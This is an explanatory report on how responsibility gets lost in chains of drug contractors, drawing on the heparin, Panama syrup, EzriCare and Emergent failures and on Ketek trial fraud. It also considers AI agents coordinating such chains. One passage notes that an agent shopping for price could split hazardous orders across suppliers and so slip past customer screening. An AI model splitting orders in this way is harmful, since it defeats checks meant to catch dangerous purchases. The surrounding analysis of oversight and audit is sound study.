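# Accountability when AI agents commission physical work through chains of contractors

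## How drug work is contracted out, and the terms needed

Drug companies often pay other firms to make, test and distribute their products. A medicine may pass through half a dozen companies before a patient takes it, and each may know little about the other steps. This arrangement is decades old and usually works, but in several disasters no firm in the chain knew enough, or was accountable for enough, to prevent the harm. AI agents can now do some of the coordination. These are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps, using tools such as email, ordering systems and payments. Whether they would make it easier or harder to hold someone responsible depends a good deal on how the chain works without them.

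### From raw material to patient

The company behind a new migraine tablet, for example, is the sponsor, the party that commissions other firms to develop, test or sell the drug on its behalf. The sponsor first writes these firms a specification, which lists the tests a material must pass and the results that count as passing, and shares what it knows about how to make the drug.

A chemical plant makes one of the raw materials and ships it in drums, along with a certificate of analysis, where the supplier states the test results for that batch. For active ingredients, the substances that give a medicine its effect, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that the certificate show the batch number, each test with its limits and result, and the original manufacturer's name and address. It also recommends that someone with authority over quality sign the certificate.

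The plant sells to a broker, who may never open a drum. The broker resells the material, sometimes after repacking it, and passes on the certificate or issues a new one. In its model certificate, the World Health Organization (WHO) advises that a reissued certificate name the laboratory that did the tests and the original manufacturer, with a copy of the original attached. FDA expects brokers of active ingredients to keep purchase orders, shipping documents and the maker's batch number, and to tell the customer who the maker was. According to WHO, FDA's section on brokers followed an investigation into the deliberate relabelling of industrial-grade ethylene glycol as pharmaceutical grade. The chemical ended up in a children's medicine and caused many deaths.

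The ingredient maker buys the drums, holds them in quarantine and tests them. FDA asks for at least one identity test on each batch and lets the maker rely on the supplier's certificate for the rest, provided the maker has a system for evaluating suppliers. The maker should fully analyse at least three batches before it reduces testing, and repeat the full analysis at intervals. For some hazardous raw materials, the certificate can replace testing altogether if the maker documents why. Material with a false certificate can therefore move some way down the chain undetected. An identity test may confirm that the named chemical is in the drum without revealing what else is in it.

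As it works, the ingredient maker fills in a batch record describing step by step how it made one batch. The record gives dates, equipment, the weights and batch numbers of the raw materials, measured results, any departures from the instructions, and the signatures of the people who performed and checked each critical step. It contains far more detail than a certificate, but FDA advises firms to keep such records at the site where the work took place, so the next firm normally receives only the ingredient and another certificate. Anyone who wants the full record has to request it or visit the site.

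The ingredient then goes to a contract manufacturer, a firm that a sponsor pays to make a drug or part of one. The manufacturer turns the ingredient into tablets, packs them and keeps its own batch record. It sends a sample and the test method to a testing laboratory, which sends back the results. The laboratory's analysts may never see the factory, and their results are only as representative of the batch as the sample is.

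The first tablets go to a clinical trial. A contract research organization (CRO), which runs laboratory studies or clinical trials for sponsors, receives the tablets and a protocol (the written plan of the trial) and returns data about patients. If regulators approve the drug, later batches go with their shipping records to a distributor and then to pharmacies, where each patient gets a box with a batch number on it.

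That number is the starting point for traceability, the ability to follow a product or result back through every step, material and instruction that produced it. In this chain, traceability depends on linking the records at each handover. The ingredient maker, for example, gives each delivery its own number on receipt. Unless its records tie that number to the supplier's, the material cannot be traced any further back. Traceability also depends on honesty, because most documents in the chain are attestations, signed statements by one party about work that the next party cannot observe.

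### Why sponsors contract out, and how far

FDA's *Contract Manufacturing Arrangements for Drugs* (2016) lists speed and efficiency, technical expertise, and more capacity as reasons for outsourcing. Another reason is financial, because a company that makes its own drug may have to invest in a factory before it knows whether the drug works. *CDMOs Play a Critical Role in the Biopharmaceutical Ecosystem* (2022) describes smaller companies increasingly outsourcing manufacture to avoid that risk. (A CDMO is a contract manufacturer that also does development work.) The article compares the smaller companies to chip firms that design processors and leave the fabrication to a foundry.

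The most extreme case is the virtual sponsor, a company with a few staff and no laboratory or plant. Large firms have also tried this model. Chorus, a unit of the drug company Eli Lilly, ran 15 to 17 projects in 19 countries with about 40 full-time employees and spent roughly three quarters of its budget externally, according to *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* (2016). The article counted only five organizations that had succeeded at virtual research and development. In *The Virtual Biotech Model* (2026), the contract manufacturer Ardena says five-person teams now routinely take a drug as far as Phase II, the middle stage of clinical trials. Ardena sells services to such teams, so it may overstate how common this is.

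The numbers for small companies in general are firmer. Emerging biopharma companies sponsored 68 percent of the clinical trials that started in 2025, up from 56 percent in 2019, according to *Therapeutic areas driving clinical trial growth* (2026) from IQVIA, which is itself a CRO. Many of these sponsors have their own laboratories, so the share sponsored by virtual companies is presumably much lower.

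How much a sponsor must keep in-house is a matter of judgment. Robert Goldman, who runs clinical development at the small company Contraline, told Schell in *Small Biotech Can Outsource The Work, But Not The Thinking* (2026) that if the CRO has a data manager, he wants someone inside Contraline who can oversee data management. He applies the same standard to clinical expertise. A company of five would struggle to meet it across manufacturing, testing and trials. It may hold every certificate in the chain but have nobody who can judge whether they are any good.

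### Task, authority, accountability and liability

Suppose a batch of the migraine tablets turns out to be contaminated. Someone who asks which firm was responsible could mean any of four things.

Doing a task, such as running a laboratory test, is different from having authority over it, which is the power to decide, for instance to reject the batch. Accountability means having to explain an outcome and bear its consequences, which can include lost business or a ruined reputation. Legal liability is narrower and covers what a court or regulator can impose, such as compensation or a fine. All four rest with one company when it does everything itself, but contracting divides them among different parties.

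US rules give much of the authority to a drug firm's quality unit, the people who can approve or reject procedures, materials and batches. The federal regulation *Responsibilities of quality control unit*, in the eCFR, extends this authority to drugs that another company makes under contract, so the sponsor's quality unit decides on work that its colleagues did not do and probably did not watch.

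Sponsor and contractor usually sign a quality agreement, a contract that divides the quality duties between them. FDA, which calls the sponsor the "owner" in manufacturing, recommends keeping this agreement separate from the commercial contract and leaving out prices and limits on liability. Assigning a task in the agreement does not release either side from its legal duties, and a sponsor generally answers for what its contractors make. After the 2008 contamination of the blood thinner heparin, Wechsler, a trade journalist, reported an FDA lawyer making this point.

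FDA illustrates the problem using hypothetical cases that follow patterns its investigators often see. In one, a testing laboratory repeatedly reports passes when its analyses showed failures. The sponsor's written procedure requires an audit of such laboratories every two years, but the sponsor has never audited this one. FDA could cite both the laboratory, which did the testing, and the sponsor, which had the authority to release the drug. But that authority was of little use because the sponsor was basing its decisions on false results.

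In a contrasting case, a contract manufacturer finds that the powder in a product keeps separating, tries to fix the equipment, and concludes that the process needs a redesign. The quality agreement gives the sponsor the final decision on such changes. The sponsor refuses, and the manufacturer continues with the flawed process. The manufacturer lacked the authority to redesign the process but could have stopped production, and FDA regards it as out of compliance for continuing.

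In a third case, a manufacturer adds reclaimed powder to a drug but leaves this step out of its batch records. It defends the records on the ground that they match the quality agreement, and FDA rejects the defence. This is a problem for investigators, because the documents match but are wrong about what went into the tablets.

In each of these cases, at least one party could have prevented the harm and can also be made to answer for it. An accountability gap is a harm for which no single party in the chain meets both conditions. The gap remains even if one party could have prevented the harm and another can be made to pay for it. Suppose the broker swapped the labels on the drums and has since dissolved the company, while the sponsor is solvent and easy to sue but had no reasonable way of finding out about the swap. A court might still make the sponsor compensate the victims, which matters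 a great deal to them, but the broker had little reason to fear the consequences of the harm.

The weak point of this definition is the word "could". A sponsor could nearly always have paid for one more test.

### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) described a version of this difficulty in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. He observed that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. He called this the problem of many hands. The usual responses appeal to hierarchy or to collective responsibility, but he thought both distort the idea of moral responsibility. He argued for judging individuals by what they caused and what they chose.

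Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, returned to the problem in relation to oil spills, bank failures and terrorist attacks, and spelled out the two criteria. A person is responsible for an outcome insofar as their act or omission helped cause it, and insofar as they acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. Much of his argument rejects excuses such as "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have". If that excuse works for one person, it works for each of the others, and then nobody is responsible. A laboratory that passed a bad batch cannot clear itself by saying that a rival would have passed it too.

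His treatment of ignorance limits that troublesome "could". Ignorance excuses only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent. Executives are therefore responsible if they should have known that mistakes of a certain kind were probable, even if they did not foresee the particular mistake. By this standard, the sponsor that never audited its laboratory could have prevented the false passes, while the sponsor deceived by a skilful forgery perhaps could not. Compulsion is no excuse in the case of the separating powder either, because the manufacturer could have stopped, even though all its options were disagreeable.

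Thompson concedes that this has limits, because the harm may be greater than all the individual shares of blame added together. He proposes appointing people in advance to monitor an organization's structure and correct it or recommend corrections, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they neglect it. They need to be independent and well informed, and he admits that these requirements conflict, because the people who know an organization best tend to have friends in it.

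Accountability is harder in a supply chain than in the settings Thompson had in mind. An agency or an oil company has someone at the top, but the broker, the laboratory and the contract manufacturer have no common superior. They are linked only by contracts, and some have no contract with the sponsor. The sponsor's quality unit is the closest equivalent to Thompson's overseer. FDA accepts in its guidance for ingredient makers that a quality unit may be one person, depending on the size of the organization, and a virtual sponsor may well have a unit that small.

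### Where an AI agent enters the chain

A coordinating agent is an AI agent that divides a goal into tasks, gives them to contractors or other agents, and acts on the results. AI systems that order laboratory work already exist. In the migraine example, such an agent might choose the testing laboratory, send the instructions, read the certificate that comes back and order the next batch of ingredient. A sponsor's project managers do these jobs now.

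The four terms apply unevenly to an AI agent. It can do a task, and a sponsor can give it authority to spend money or accept results, but it has no money of its own to pay damages and no licence to lose. It may well be able to prevent a harm, and so meet the first condition for closing an accountability gap, but a person or company has to meet the second. Schell says small companies get into trouble with AI the same way they do with CROs, by assuming they have handed off responsibility along with the work.

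Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, is more pessimistic about agents. He argues that they break accountability in three ways: the decision is spread over many steps, the evidence is scattered over several systems, and it becomes unclear whose decision it was. He took six kinds of information that an investigator would want about an automated decision, such as its context, its logic and any human override, and asked which of them different types of system could supply. Fixed-rule systems could supply five in full, and agents could supply none. The analysis is theoretical, uses a framework he built for fraud detection and regulatory compliance, and leaves experiments to later work. It also doesn't compare agents with a chain of human firms whose batch records are kept in several buildings, which is the comparison that matters most here.

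That comparison depends on three functions. The first is traceability, which an agent could plausibly improve or weaken. Software can log every instruction it sends, which busy project managers do not, but the log may show what the agent ordered and not why. The second is auditing, which means checking whether a party works as it claims, through visits or a review of its records. FDA already recommends that contracts give the sponsor the right to audit its contractors. If an agent coordinates the work, somebody has to audit the agent as well.

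The third is detecting dangerous or illicit orders. Suppliers of hazardous materials can screen customers by checking who is ordering and for what purpose. The familiar way around these checks is to split an order among suppliers so that none of them sees the whole. Until now, splitting an order has usually taken some effort, which hinted at intent, but an agent that shops around for price and delivery time could do it by accident.

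## How responsibility was spread among contract manufacturers

Chains of contractors run entirely by people have failed often enough to give a baseline for judging AI agents. Four failures are unusually well documented: contaminated heparin in 2007–08, poisonous cough syrup in Panama in 2006, contaminated eye drops in the United States in 2022–23, and ruined Covid vaccines in Baltimore from 2020 to 2022. What the firms knew varied a good deal, from Panama, where almost nobody knew anything about the drums of syrup ingredients, to Baltimore, where almost everybody knew about the problems at the plant.

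### Heparin: a fake that passed the tests

Hospitals give patients heparin before heart surgery and dialysis to prevent blood clots. Manufacturers extract it from pig intestines, and US firms get most of the crude material from China. GAO's *Response to Heparin Contamination Helped Protect Public Health* (2010), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, describes the supply chain. Small workshops in Chinese villages extracted the crude heparin. Consolidators bought lots from various workshops, mixed them and sold the mixture to plants that refined it into the active ingredient. One of these plants was Changzhou SPL, a joint venture between the American firm Scientific Protein Laboratories (SPL) and Techpool, a neighboring Chinese consolidator. Baxter, which supplied about half of the US market, bought the ingredient and made the injections.

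Someone, probably upstream of Changzhou SPL, bulked out the crude heparin with oversulfated chondroitin sulfate (OSCS), a chemically altered version of a cheap dietary supplement that, like heparin, prevents clotting. An FDA official said OSCS cost about $20 a kilogram to produce, compared with $2,000 for crude heparin, according to *The Heparin Disaster* (2008), a staff statement from the congressional Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations. The ingredient maker and Baxter both had to run the standard pharmacopoeia tests, which did not detect OSCS.

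The FDA believes the motive was money. The Pew Charitable Trusts, a research and advocacy organization, point out that disease had shrunk China's pig herds and that the price of heparin more than doubled between May and November 2007. But firms that later tested stored samples found OSCS in crude heparin from as early as May 2006, so the price rise cannot have started the fraud, though it may have encouraged it.

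Nobody knows how many people died from contaminated heparin. The congressional staff gave a figure of at least 81 deaths and hundreds of severe allergic reactions. Such figures rest on reports to FDA, which show only that a patient received a drug and then died. When FDA examined 94 of these reports, it judged heparin a "probable or likely" cause of three of the deaths. It could not establish whether the heparin in those three cases was contaminated, because the reports did not give the lot number. GAO found lot numbers in only 13 of the 94 reports. Many of the patients were already very ill, and 63 of the reports listed more than one medical condition.

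The reports could also undercount the harm, since doctors and patients do not have to report anything. The evidence that contaminated heparin harmed patients as a group is much stronger than the evidence that it caused any one death. The FDA received reports of 176 adverse events that took place in February 2008, compared with 13 in February 2007 and 7 in February 2009. Publicity may explain part of that jump, but probably not most of it.

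FDA first had a chance to examine the plant in 2004, when Baxter applied to use Changzhou SPL as its supplier. An FDA chemist requesting an inspection picked "Changzhou Pharmaceutical" from a drop-down menu instead of "Changzhou SPL Pharmaceutical". He entered the correct application numbers, but the software did not compare them with the name. FDA had inspected the other plant in 2002, for a diuretic and an antibiotic, and the official who decided on inspections later gave that visit as one possible reason for not ordering another. FDA therefore approved Changzhou SPL as a heparin source without ever inspecting its plant.

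China's drug regulator did not oversee the plant because the authorities had listed it as a chemical factory. Baxter's own records show that it knew FDA had not inspected the site. It nevertheless relied on another company's earlier assessment, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts, and did not send its own auditors until September 2007. The auditors raised some problems, which they accepted as resolved in a letter of February 26, 2008. FDA inspected the plant that same month and found that it could not show that its process removed impurities and had no adequate system for evaluating its suppliers of crude heparin. The congressional staff concluded that either Baxter's auditors were "less than competent" or the plant had deteriorated drastically in five months. FDA's inspectors did have the advantage of already knowing that something had gone wrong.

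The congressional staff, who were very critical of FDA, conceded that an inspection in 2004 would not have detected the adulterant, OSCS, which arrived years later. They argued that it might have exposed the plant's missing registration and other weaknesses and so kept it out of the supply chain. This is plausible, but a better plant could have bought the same crude heparin and run the same tests. By April 2008, FDA had helped trace contaminated heparin from about 12 Chinese sources to manufacturers in 11 countries. So many plants had missed OSCS that inspecting one of them would probably have made little difference to the fraud.

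Baxter recalled nine lots of its heparin on January 17, 2008, after it and the health agencies had linked the reactions to the drug. It soon wanted to recall nearly all of its heparin, but FDA asked it to wait until APP, the other large supplier, could cover the market. The wider recall came on February 29. In the meantime, FDA advised doctors who had no alternative to use the lowest necessary dose and give it slowly.

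Investigators never found the point where OSCS entered the chain. Workshops and consolidators turned away Baxter's investigators. Two consolidators gave FDA only partial access, and one refused to show its laboratory or records. FDA classified both visits as "no action indicated", partly because a refusal generally did not justify blocking a firm's imports. Chinese authorities had sealed some companies' heparin stocks, which stopped at least one company from working out which of its suppliers had sold it contaminated material. The authorities denied that the contamination had happened in China and declined FDA's request to conduct a criminal investigation there.

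FDA and the drug companies blamed someone upstream in China, and congressional staff also blamed FDA and Baxter. FDA effectively shut Changzhou SPL out of the US market with a warning letter, and placed seven establishments on a list that let it detain their heparin without examining it. As of 2012, nobody had identified or punished the people who added the OSCS.

Of the four cases, this one comes closest to a true accountability gap. Nobody could find the adulterers, who could have prevented the harm. Baxter was easy to find, but the required tests could not detect the fake. Baxter could have audited the plant earlier and insisted on seeing the workshops. It is doubtful that this would have achieved much, because the workshops refused to admit its investigators even after patients had died.

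### Panama: a certificate with a new name at each stop

In 2006 a Panamanian government laboratory made sugar-free cough syrup with what its staff believed was glycerin, a harmless sweet liquid. The barrels contained diethylene glycol, an industrial solvent that is used in some antifreeze and causes kidney failure and paralysis. The solvent ended up in 260,000 bottles of cold medicine. Families reported 365 deaths, and officials had confirmed 100 of them by the time Bogdanich and Hooker (2007), reporters for *The New York Times*, traced the 46 barrels to a factory near the Yangtze delta.

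The factory's certificate of analysis gave the purity as 99.5 percent. This section describes what happened to the paperwork on the way to Panama and what the firms later told reporters about it.

| Firm | What it did | What its representative said later |
|---|---|---|
| Taixing Glycerine Factory, China | Issued the original certificate for "TD" glycerin | It made only industrial-grade glycerin and had no connection with Panama or Spain |
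| CNSC Fortune Way, Beijing | Translated the certificate into English and put its own name at the top instead of the factory's | He did not remember the transaction |
| Rasfer International, Barcelona | Copied the analysis and added its own logo | Fortune Way had not told it who made the syrup, and Medicom had never asked |
| Medicom, Panama | Changed the expiry date on the syrup, according to officials | It had acted in good faith and somebody had tricked it |

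None of the three trading companies tested the syrup, and it is not publicly known whether the factory did. By the time the barrels left Barcelona, the test results carried the logo of a Spanish company that had not produced them and could not name the syrup's maker.

The only clue left in the documents was the letters "TD", which appeared on nearly all of them. A former salesman at the factory told the reporters that the letters stood for *tidai*, the Chinese word for "substitute". Spanish medical authorities had thought they referred to a manufacturing process, and Chinese inspectors had thought they referred to a secret formula.

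The traders had a commercial reason to remove the manufacturer's name, because a customer who knew it could buy direct next time. After a very similar poisoning killed at least 88 children in Haiti in 1996, traders described this practice to an FDA investigator as "neutralization". That syrup had passed through six hands. An FDA investigator got into the suspected Chinese plant about a year and a half after the inquiry began, but by then it no longer made glycerin and had no records to inspect. Health experts at a workshop in Washington in 1997 recommended certificates that would let a user trace a product through every broker to its original manufacturer, but Panama's laboratory still had no such certificate nine years later.

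The laboratory could still have tested the syrup. A cheaper and more accurate test for diethylene glycol had become available after the Haitian deaths, and the barrels sat in Panama for more than two years before anyone used them. The laboratory was the last party able to catch the fault and probably had the strongest duty to do so, since it was making medicine and the others were only reselling a chemical. Testing would have cut into the traders' small profits. Rasfer bought the 46 barrels for $9,900 and sold them for $11,322, leaving $1,422 before expenses.

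Panamanian prosecutors investigated officials of both the importer and the government agency. Medical Xpress (2009) reported that by September 2009 a director of Medicom had spent a year in detention while the investigation continued. In China, the drug regulator decided that it had no jurisdiction over the factory because the factory had no certificate to make medicines. By that reasoning, a firm could apparently avoid drug law by selling drug ingredients without permission. The regulator also decided that Fortune Way, as an exporter, was not in the pharmaceutical business. It said it had passed the case to another agency, whose local director told Bogdanich and Hooker that he was not aware of any investigation.

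Chinese authorities acted differently when the victims were Chinese. In the same year, Wang Guiping, a former tailor, used forged licences and laboratory reports to sell diethylene glycol to a drug maker in northeastern China, and at least 18 patients died. Police arrested him, and the authorities closed the drug plant and prosecuted five of its employees. The Taixing factory had bought its diethylene glycol from the same manufacturer as Wang.

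Similar poisonings have continued. In 2022, contaminated syrups turned up in the Gambia, and the Philippine FDA, citing a WHO alert, named the Indian company Maiden Pharmaceuticals as their only source. Wingrove (2023), in *Cough syrup deaths overseas prompts US crackdown on toxic testing*, counted at least 28 companies that the US FDA reprimanded that year for failing to prove that they adequately tested ingredients for diethylene glycol and the related ethylene glycol.

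In the autumn of 2025, more than 20 children in central India died after taking Coldrif, a cough syrup made by Sresan Pharmaceutical in the southern state of Tamil Nadu. Government tests there found that 48.6 percent of the syrup was the poison diethylene glycol, and police arrested the company's owner. The maker and the patients were in the same country. A long chain of foreign traders makes the poison harder to trace, but even without one, a manufacturer that doesn't test its solvent can kill people.

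### Artificial tears: a brand that could not speak to its factory

EzriCare, a small company in New Jersey, sold eye drops called Artificial Tears under its own name. Global Pharma Healthcare made them in Tamil Nadu, and Aru Pharma, in New York State, imported them. In 2022 and 2023 an outbreak of antibiotic-resistant *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* bacteria affected more than 80 people in the United States. Four died and at least 14 suffered vision loss, according to the FDA's *EzriCare LLC* (2024), a warning letter to the company.

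The evidence linking the drops to patients' infections was much stronger than in the heparin case. The FDA tested unopened bottles and found that 18 batches of Global Pharma's drops were not sterile, 14 of them EzriCare's. Bacteria from three batches were close genetic matches to more than 85 samples from the outbreak.

*Global Pharma Healthcare Private Limited* (2023), FDA's letter to the manufacturer, describes a plant that lacked or had not proven nearly all the safeguards that keep a product sterile. Global Pharma had no study showing that its sterilization method worked. It ran its filling machine outside the design limits for every batch it sent to the United States, and inspectors saw a grease-like residue on surfaces that workers had already cleaned. The drops came in multi-dose bottles but contained no preservative.

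The company also trusted its suppliers' paperwork more than the rules allow. It accepted two lots of the active ingredient based on a certificate, without even an identity test, and supposedly sterile caps and plugs without adequate testing. It also used pre-filled batch release documents, so part of the record of a release decision could exist before anyone had made the decision.

EzriCare knew almost none of this. In a February 2023 press release, EzriCare (2023) said its only role was to design an exterior label and market the product. In its reply to FDA that April, EzriCare (2023) again attributed the formulation, packaging design and manufacturing to Global Pharma. It also told FDA that an intermediary had refused it direct contact with its manufacturer "on multiple occasions". EzriCare kept selling the drops despite these refusals. FDA redacted the intermediary's name, so it is unclear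 whether it was Aru Pharma.

EzriCare could not show FDA any written agreement that required its manufacturers to follow good manufacturing practice, and it had no adequate procedure for checking them. The factory in India had no direct way of receiving customer complaints. EzriCare did receive them, but it had no written procedure for handling them and neither documented nor investigated them.

FDA had not inspected the factory since it began exporting to the United States, according to a law firm's article on JD Supra, which explains that inspections before approval are mandatory for prescription drugs but not for over-the-counter ones. In November 2022 FDA asked Global Pharma for records. The company's response showed that its controls against ethylene glycol and diethylene glycol, the poison in the Panama case, were poor in other products. FDA blocked the company's imports on January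 3, 2023 for that reason, not because of bacteria in the eye drops. Bottles already in the country stayed on sale until FDA recommended a recall at the end of the month. Global Pharma began the recall on February 2, and the Global Pharma Healthcare recall notice listed Aru Pharma and Delsam Pharma as the distributors being notified.

Global Pharma argued in its defence that an outside laboratory had found no *Pseudomonas* in samples from the factory and that stored bottles had passed sterility tests. FDA was not persuaded, because the factory samples dated from January 2023, many months after the last US batches, and because contamination is uneven enough that some bottles from a bad batch can pass.

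FDA told EzriCare that it was responsible for the quality of its drugs regardless of its agreements, and told Global Pharma much the same. Global Pharma suspended production for the US market, and EzriCare agreed to stop distributing all drugs. There was no accountability gap in the strict sense, because either company could have prevented the harm and FDA could act against both. Thompson would not excuse EzriCare's ignorance either, because EzriCare did not need expertise in sterile manufacturing to realize that it could not vouch for drugs from a factory it could not communicate with.

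### Emergent BioSolutions: many warnings and no halt

In 2020 the US government was in a hurry to produce Covid vaccines. It recommended that Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca use Emergent BioSolutions, a contract manufacturer that ran the Bayview plant in Baltimore. Emergent signed agreements worth $482 million with Johnson & Johnson and $174 million with AstraZeneca, on top of a $628 million government contract. Bayview made both vaccines, which used modified viruses.

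*The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), a staff report from the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, used internal emails to establish who knew what.

| Date | Who knew | What they knew | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | FDA and BARDA, a federal agency that funds medicines for emergencies | Bayview's staff lacked training, and its separation of work areas was inadequate to prevent contamination | The government awarded its contract in May |
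| June 2020 | Both sponsors | Their own audits had found weak contamination control | They accepted Emergent's plans to fix the faults and finalized their agreements in July |
| June 2020 | Emergent's head of manufacturing | He had warned senior colleagues about quality systems "for a few years" | In July he told AstraZeneca he was confident in those systems |
| November 2020 | Johnson & Johnson | Emergent had limited experience, and there were problems with mould and housekeeping | Senior executives agreed to go ahead |
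| February 2021 | Several Emergent managers | Two containers of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine had a possible quality problem | Employees removed the warning tags about an hour before an FDA tour and replaced them that evening |
| March 5, 2021 | Johnson & Johnson | A batch had failed a test, and later work showed that AstraZeneca's vaccine had contaminated it | Emergent informed AstraZeneca and the government on March 26 |

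FDA, BARDA and both sponsors had all examined the Baltimore plant before commercial production began, and all had found serious faults, so the problem was not a lack of checking. AstraZeneca sent a team in November 2020 after microbes had ruined several batches, and the team concluded that poor cleaning was partly to blame. In April 2021, weeks after the cross-contamination was discovered, Johnson & Johnson's own quality staff in the plant saw workers cross a line meant to separate dirty and clean areas, then cross it again after the area had been cleaned.

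Some of the warnings did not reach the people who needed them. Robert Kadlec, the senior health official responsible for emergency preparedness, told investigators that nobody had informed him of the inspectors' findings before BARDA awarded the contract. *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), an August update from the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, reports that he also said he did not know about the later audits. But the sponsors and the Emergent executives negotiating with them did know.

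Early reports put the number of contaminated doses at 15 million. The House report of May 2022 counted nearly 400 million doses destroyed or awaiting destruction, and the August update raised the total to 525 million. Not all of these were contaminated. About 60 million expired in quarantine, and the last 135 million became unusable after one batch failed inspection. FDA also cleared more than 180 million doses from the plant after testing them. No contaminated doses reached the public, according to McKnight's Senior Living, a trade publication. Testing before release worked, and the harm was the waste of vaccine during a shortage.

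The government stopped production in April 2021 and allowed production of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine to resume that summer. KFF Health News' *Emergent Factory Hid Vaccine Troubles From FDA, Congressional Report Finds* reports that Emergent maintained it had been "forthcoming with the FDA". An FDA official said the agency was partly to blame because it should not have assumed that an experienced manufacturer would make these vaccines well.

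Others bore most of the cost. Emergent kept the $330 million that the government had already paid. To avoid a long legal fight, the government ended the contract by agreement, saving the remaining $320 million. AstraZeneca paid Emergent more than $21 million for 18 unusable batches, and Johnson & Johnson spent over $11 million dealing with the faults behind the cross-contamination. Senior Emergent executives received raises and bonuses. Johnson & Johnson moved to end its agreement only in May 2022, after the House report had revealed the incident with the tags. A Johnson & Johnson representative distinguished between being unable to make something and withholding information.

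The sponsors had some reason to continue, because a better plant might have taken months to find and people were dying. But several parties could have halted production, and each had a reason to leave the decision to somebody else. The sponsors were using a plant that the government had recommended and paid to reserve, while the government could point to the sponsors' audits and Emergent's promises. Thompson's argument about excuses applies here. Each party's reliance on the others may explain its decision, but it does not remove that party's share of the responsibility.

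### The mechanisms behind the failures

A product can become hard to trace when traders remove the manufacturer's name or when the output of several manufacturers is mixed. If the traders had left the factory's name on the Panama certificate, a buyer could have found out that the factory had no authority to make drug ingredients. Names would have helped less with heparin, because consolidators mixed the output of many workshops. Perfect records would have shown which workshops contributed to a batch, but investigators would also have needed a stored sample from each one to find out which was responsible. A missing lot number at the hospital also makes it impossible to connect a death with a particular batch.

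Relying on certificates is a separate weakness, because a document can have a clear origin and still be useless as evidence. A company that copies a supplier's certificate adds its own name but no new test. A buyer who sees a familiar logo may assume that the company tested the product, when it only repeated an earlier result or nobody ran a test at all. In the heparin case, the test results may have been honest, but the standard tests could not distinguish heparin from the contaminant OSCS. A truthful certificate would therefore have been as misleading as a forged one, and better signatures or tamper-proof records would not have helped.

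Some checks never happened because each party assumed that another had done them. Baxter relied on a different company's assessment of Changzhou SPL, and FDA's decision not to inspect may have been based on a visit to a different factory. Global Pharma relied on certificates without first establishing that its suppliers' results were reliable. Relying on another party's checks is often sensible, because medicines would cost far more if every firm repeated every test, but it is safe only if somebody keeps track of which checks have been done.

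Firms also have incentives not to look. A trader who tests a shipment and finds poison is left with 46 barrels it cannot honestly sell. If it doesn't test, it makes its $1,422 and can later say that somebody tricked it. EzriCare would have had to give up a product if it had insisted on seeing the factory and the intermediary had still refused. Penalties could change these incentives, but only for firms that expect investigators to find them, and traders made that less likely by routinely removing names.

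People inspected Emergent repeatedly but had an incentive not to act on what they found. The company needed the contracts, the sponsors needed capacity and the government needed vaccines. When BARDA asked about the causes of the contamination in March 2021, an Emergent executive suggested replying that the company would share the details through Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary once the investigation was over. Solving this problem required someone who had the authority to stop production and less to lose than the others by using it, which more inspections would not have provided.

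## How responsibility was spread among contract research organizations

A contract research organization (CRO) delivers data, which are harder to check than the tablets or eye drops a contract manufacturer delivers. A sponsor can retest a drum of glycerin it doubts, but it cannot retake a blood pressure reading from last winter. It can only compare the reading with other records, most of which come from the same people at the same clinic. If those people made their records agree, comparing them will not reveal a false reading.

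The sponsor also learns about patients only indirectly. In a typical trial, doctors treat patients at their own clinics and copy the results onto forms. The CRO sends monitors to compare some of these forms with the medical charts, and the sponsor receives a database. The database normally identifies patients by number to protect their privacy, so the sponsor can't call them to ask whether they took the pills.

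### Ketek: a fraud that the monitors noticed

Ketek was an antibiotic from Aventis, which became part of Sanofi-Aventis in 2004. After FDA's outside advisers asked for a large safety study, Aventis ran Study 3014 in the winter of 2001–02 to compare Ketek with Augmentin, a common antibiotic. Some 1,800 doctors enrolled about 24,000 patients with respiratory infections in about three months. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Ketek Clinical Study Fraud* (2008), the record of a congressional hearing, contains testimony from most of the organizations involved. Aventis paid PPD, a contract research organization (CRO), roughly $20 million for work on the study that included monitoring the doctors.

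Each doctor received $400 per patient. Anne Kirkman Campbell, who practised alone in Gadsden, Alabama, and had never run an FDA-regulated study, enrolled 407 people, more than any other doctor. One monitor estimated that this was 1 percent of the town's adults. Another clinic in Gadsden enrolled 12. Doctors enrolled patients by phoning an automated system, which also prompted the accounts department to pay them, and Kirkman Campbell's calls often came about a minute apart. The study plan recommended no more than 50 patients per clinic. In December 2001 Aventis raised the limit to 500 without strengthening the monitoring to match.

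The fraud was hard to detect in one respect, because Kirkman Campbell used real patients with real charts. Sanofi-Aventis said investigators found only one patient she had invented. Many of the others did not know they were in a trial.

Other signs of trouble were fairly obvious. The FDA's *Warning Letter* (2007) to Sanofi-Aventis describes what PPD's monitors found in February 2002 and when they told Aventis. Blood results from different patients were so alike that they might have come from a single sample. Many patients had joined the study seconds apart, often while the office was closed for lunch. The signature on one consent form seemed to be in the study coordinator's handwriting. The forms for the first 360 patients reported no side effects.

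PPD took these concerns to Aventis in a conference call on March 4. Aventis had a statistician examine the blood results. He found a similar pattern at another busy clinic and took it as reassurance rather than a second warning. The company did not follow up on the suspect signature until October. Its auditors then ruled out forgery, partly because the two signatures looked so different that nobody seemed to have tried to match them.

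Aventis dealt with most of the other problems through "memos to file", notes recording that a clinic had broken a rule. It produced more than 125 of these for Kirkman Campbell's clinic. One Aventis manager told FDA that the memos were a way of training her, but conceded that this had little value once all her patients had finished the study. FDA rules required Aventis either to make a noncompliant doctor comply promptly or to drop the doctor and notify the agency. The memos supported a claim that Aventis had made her comply, but they did not make her data more reliable.

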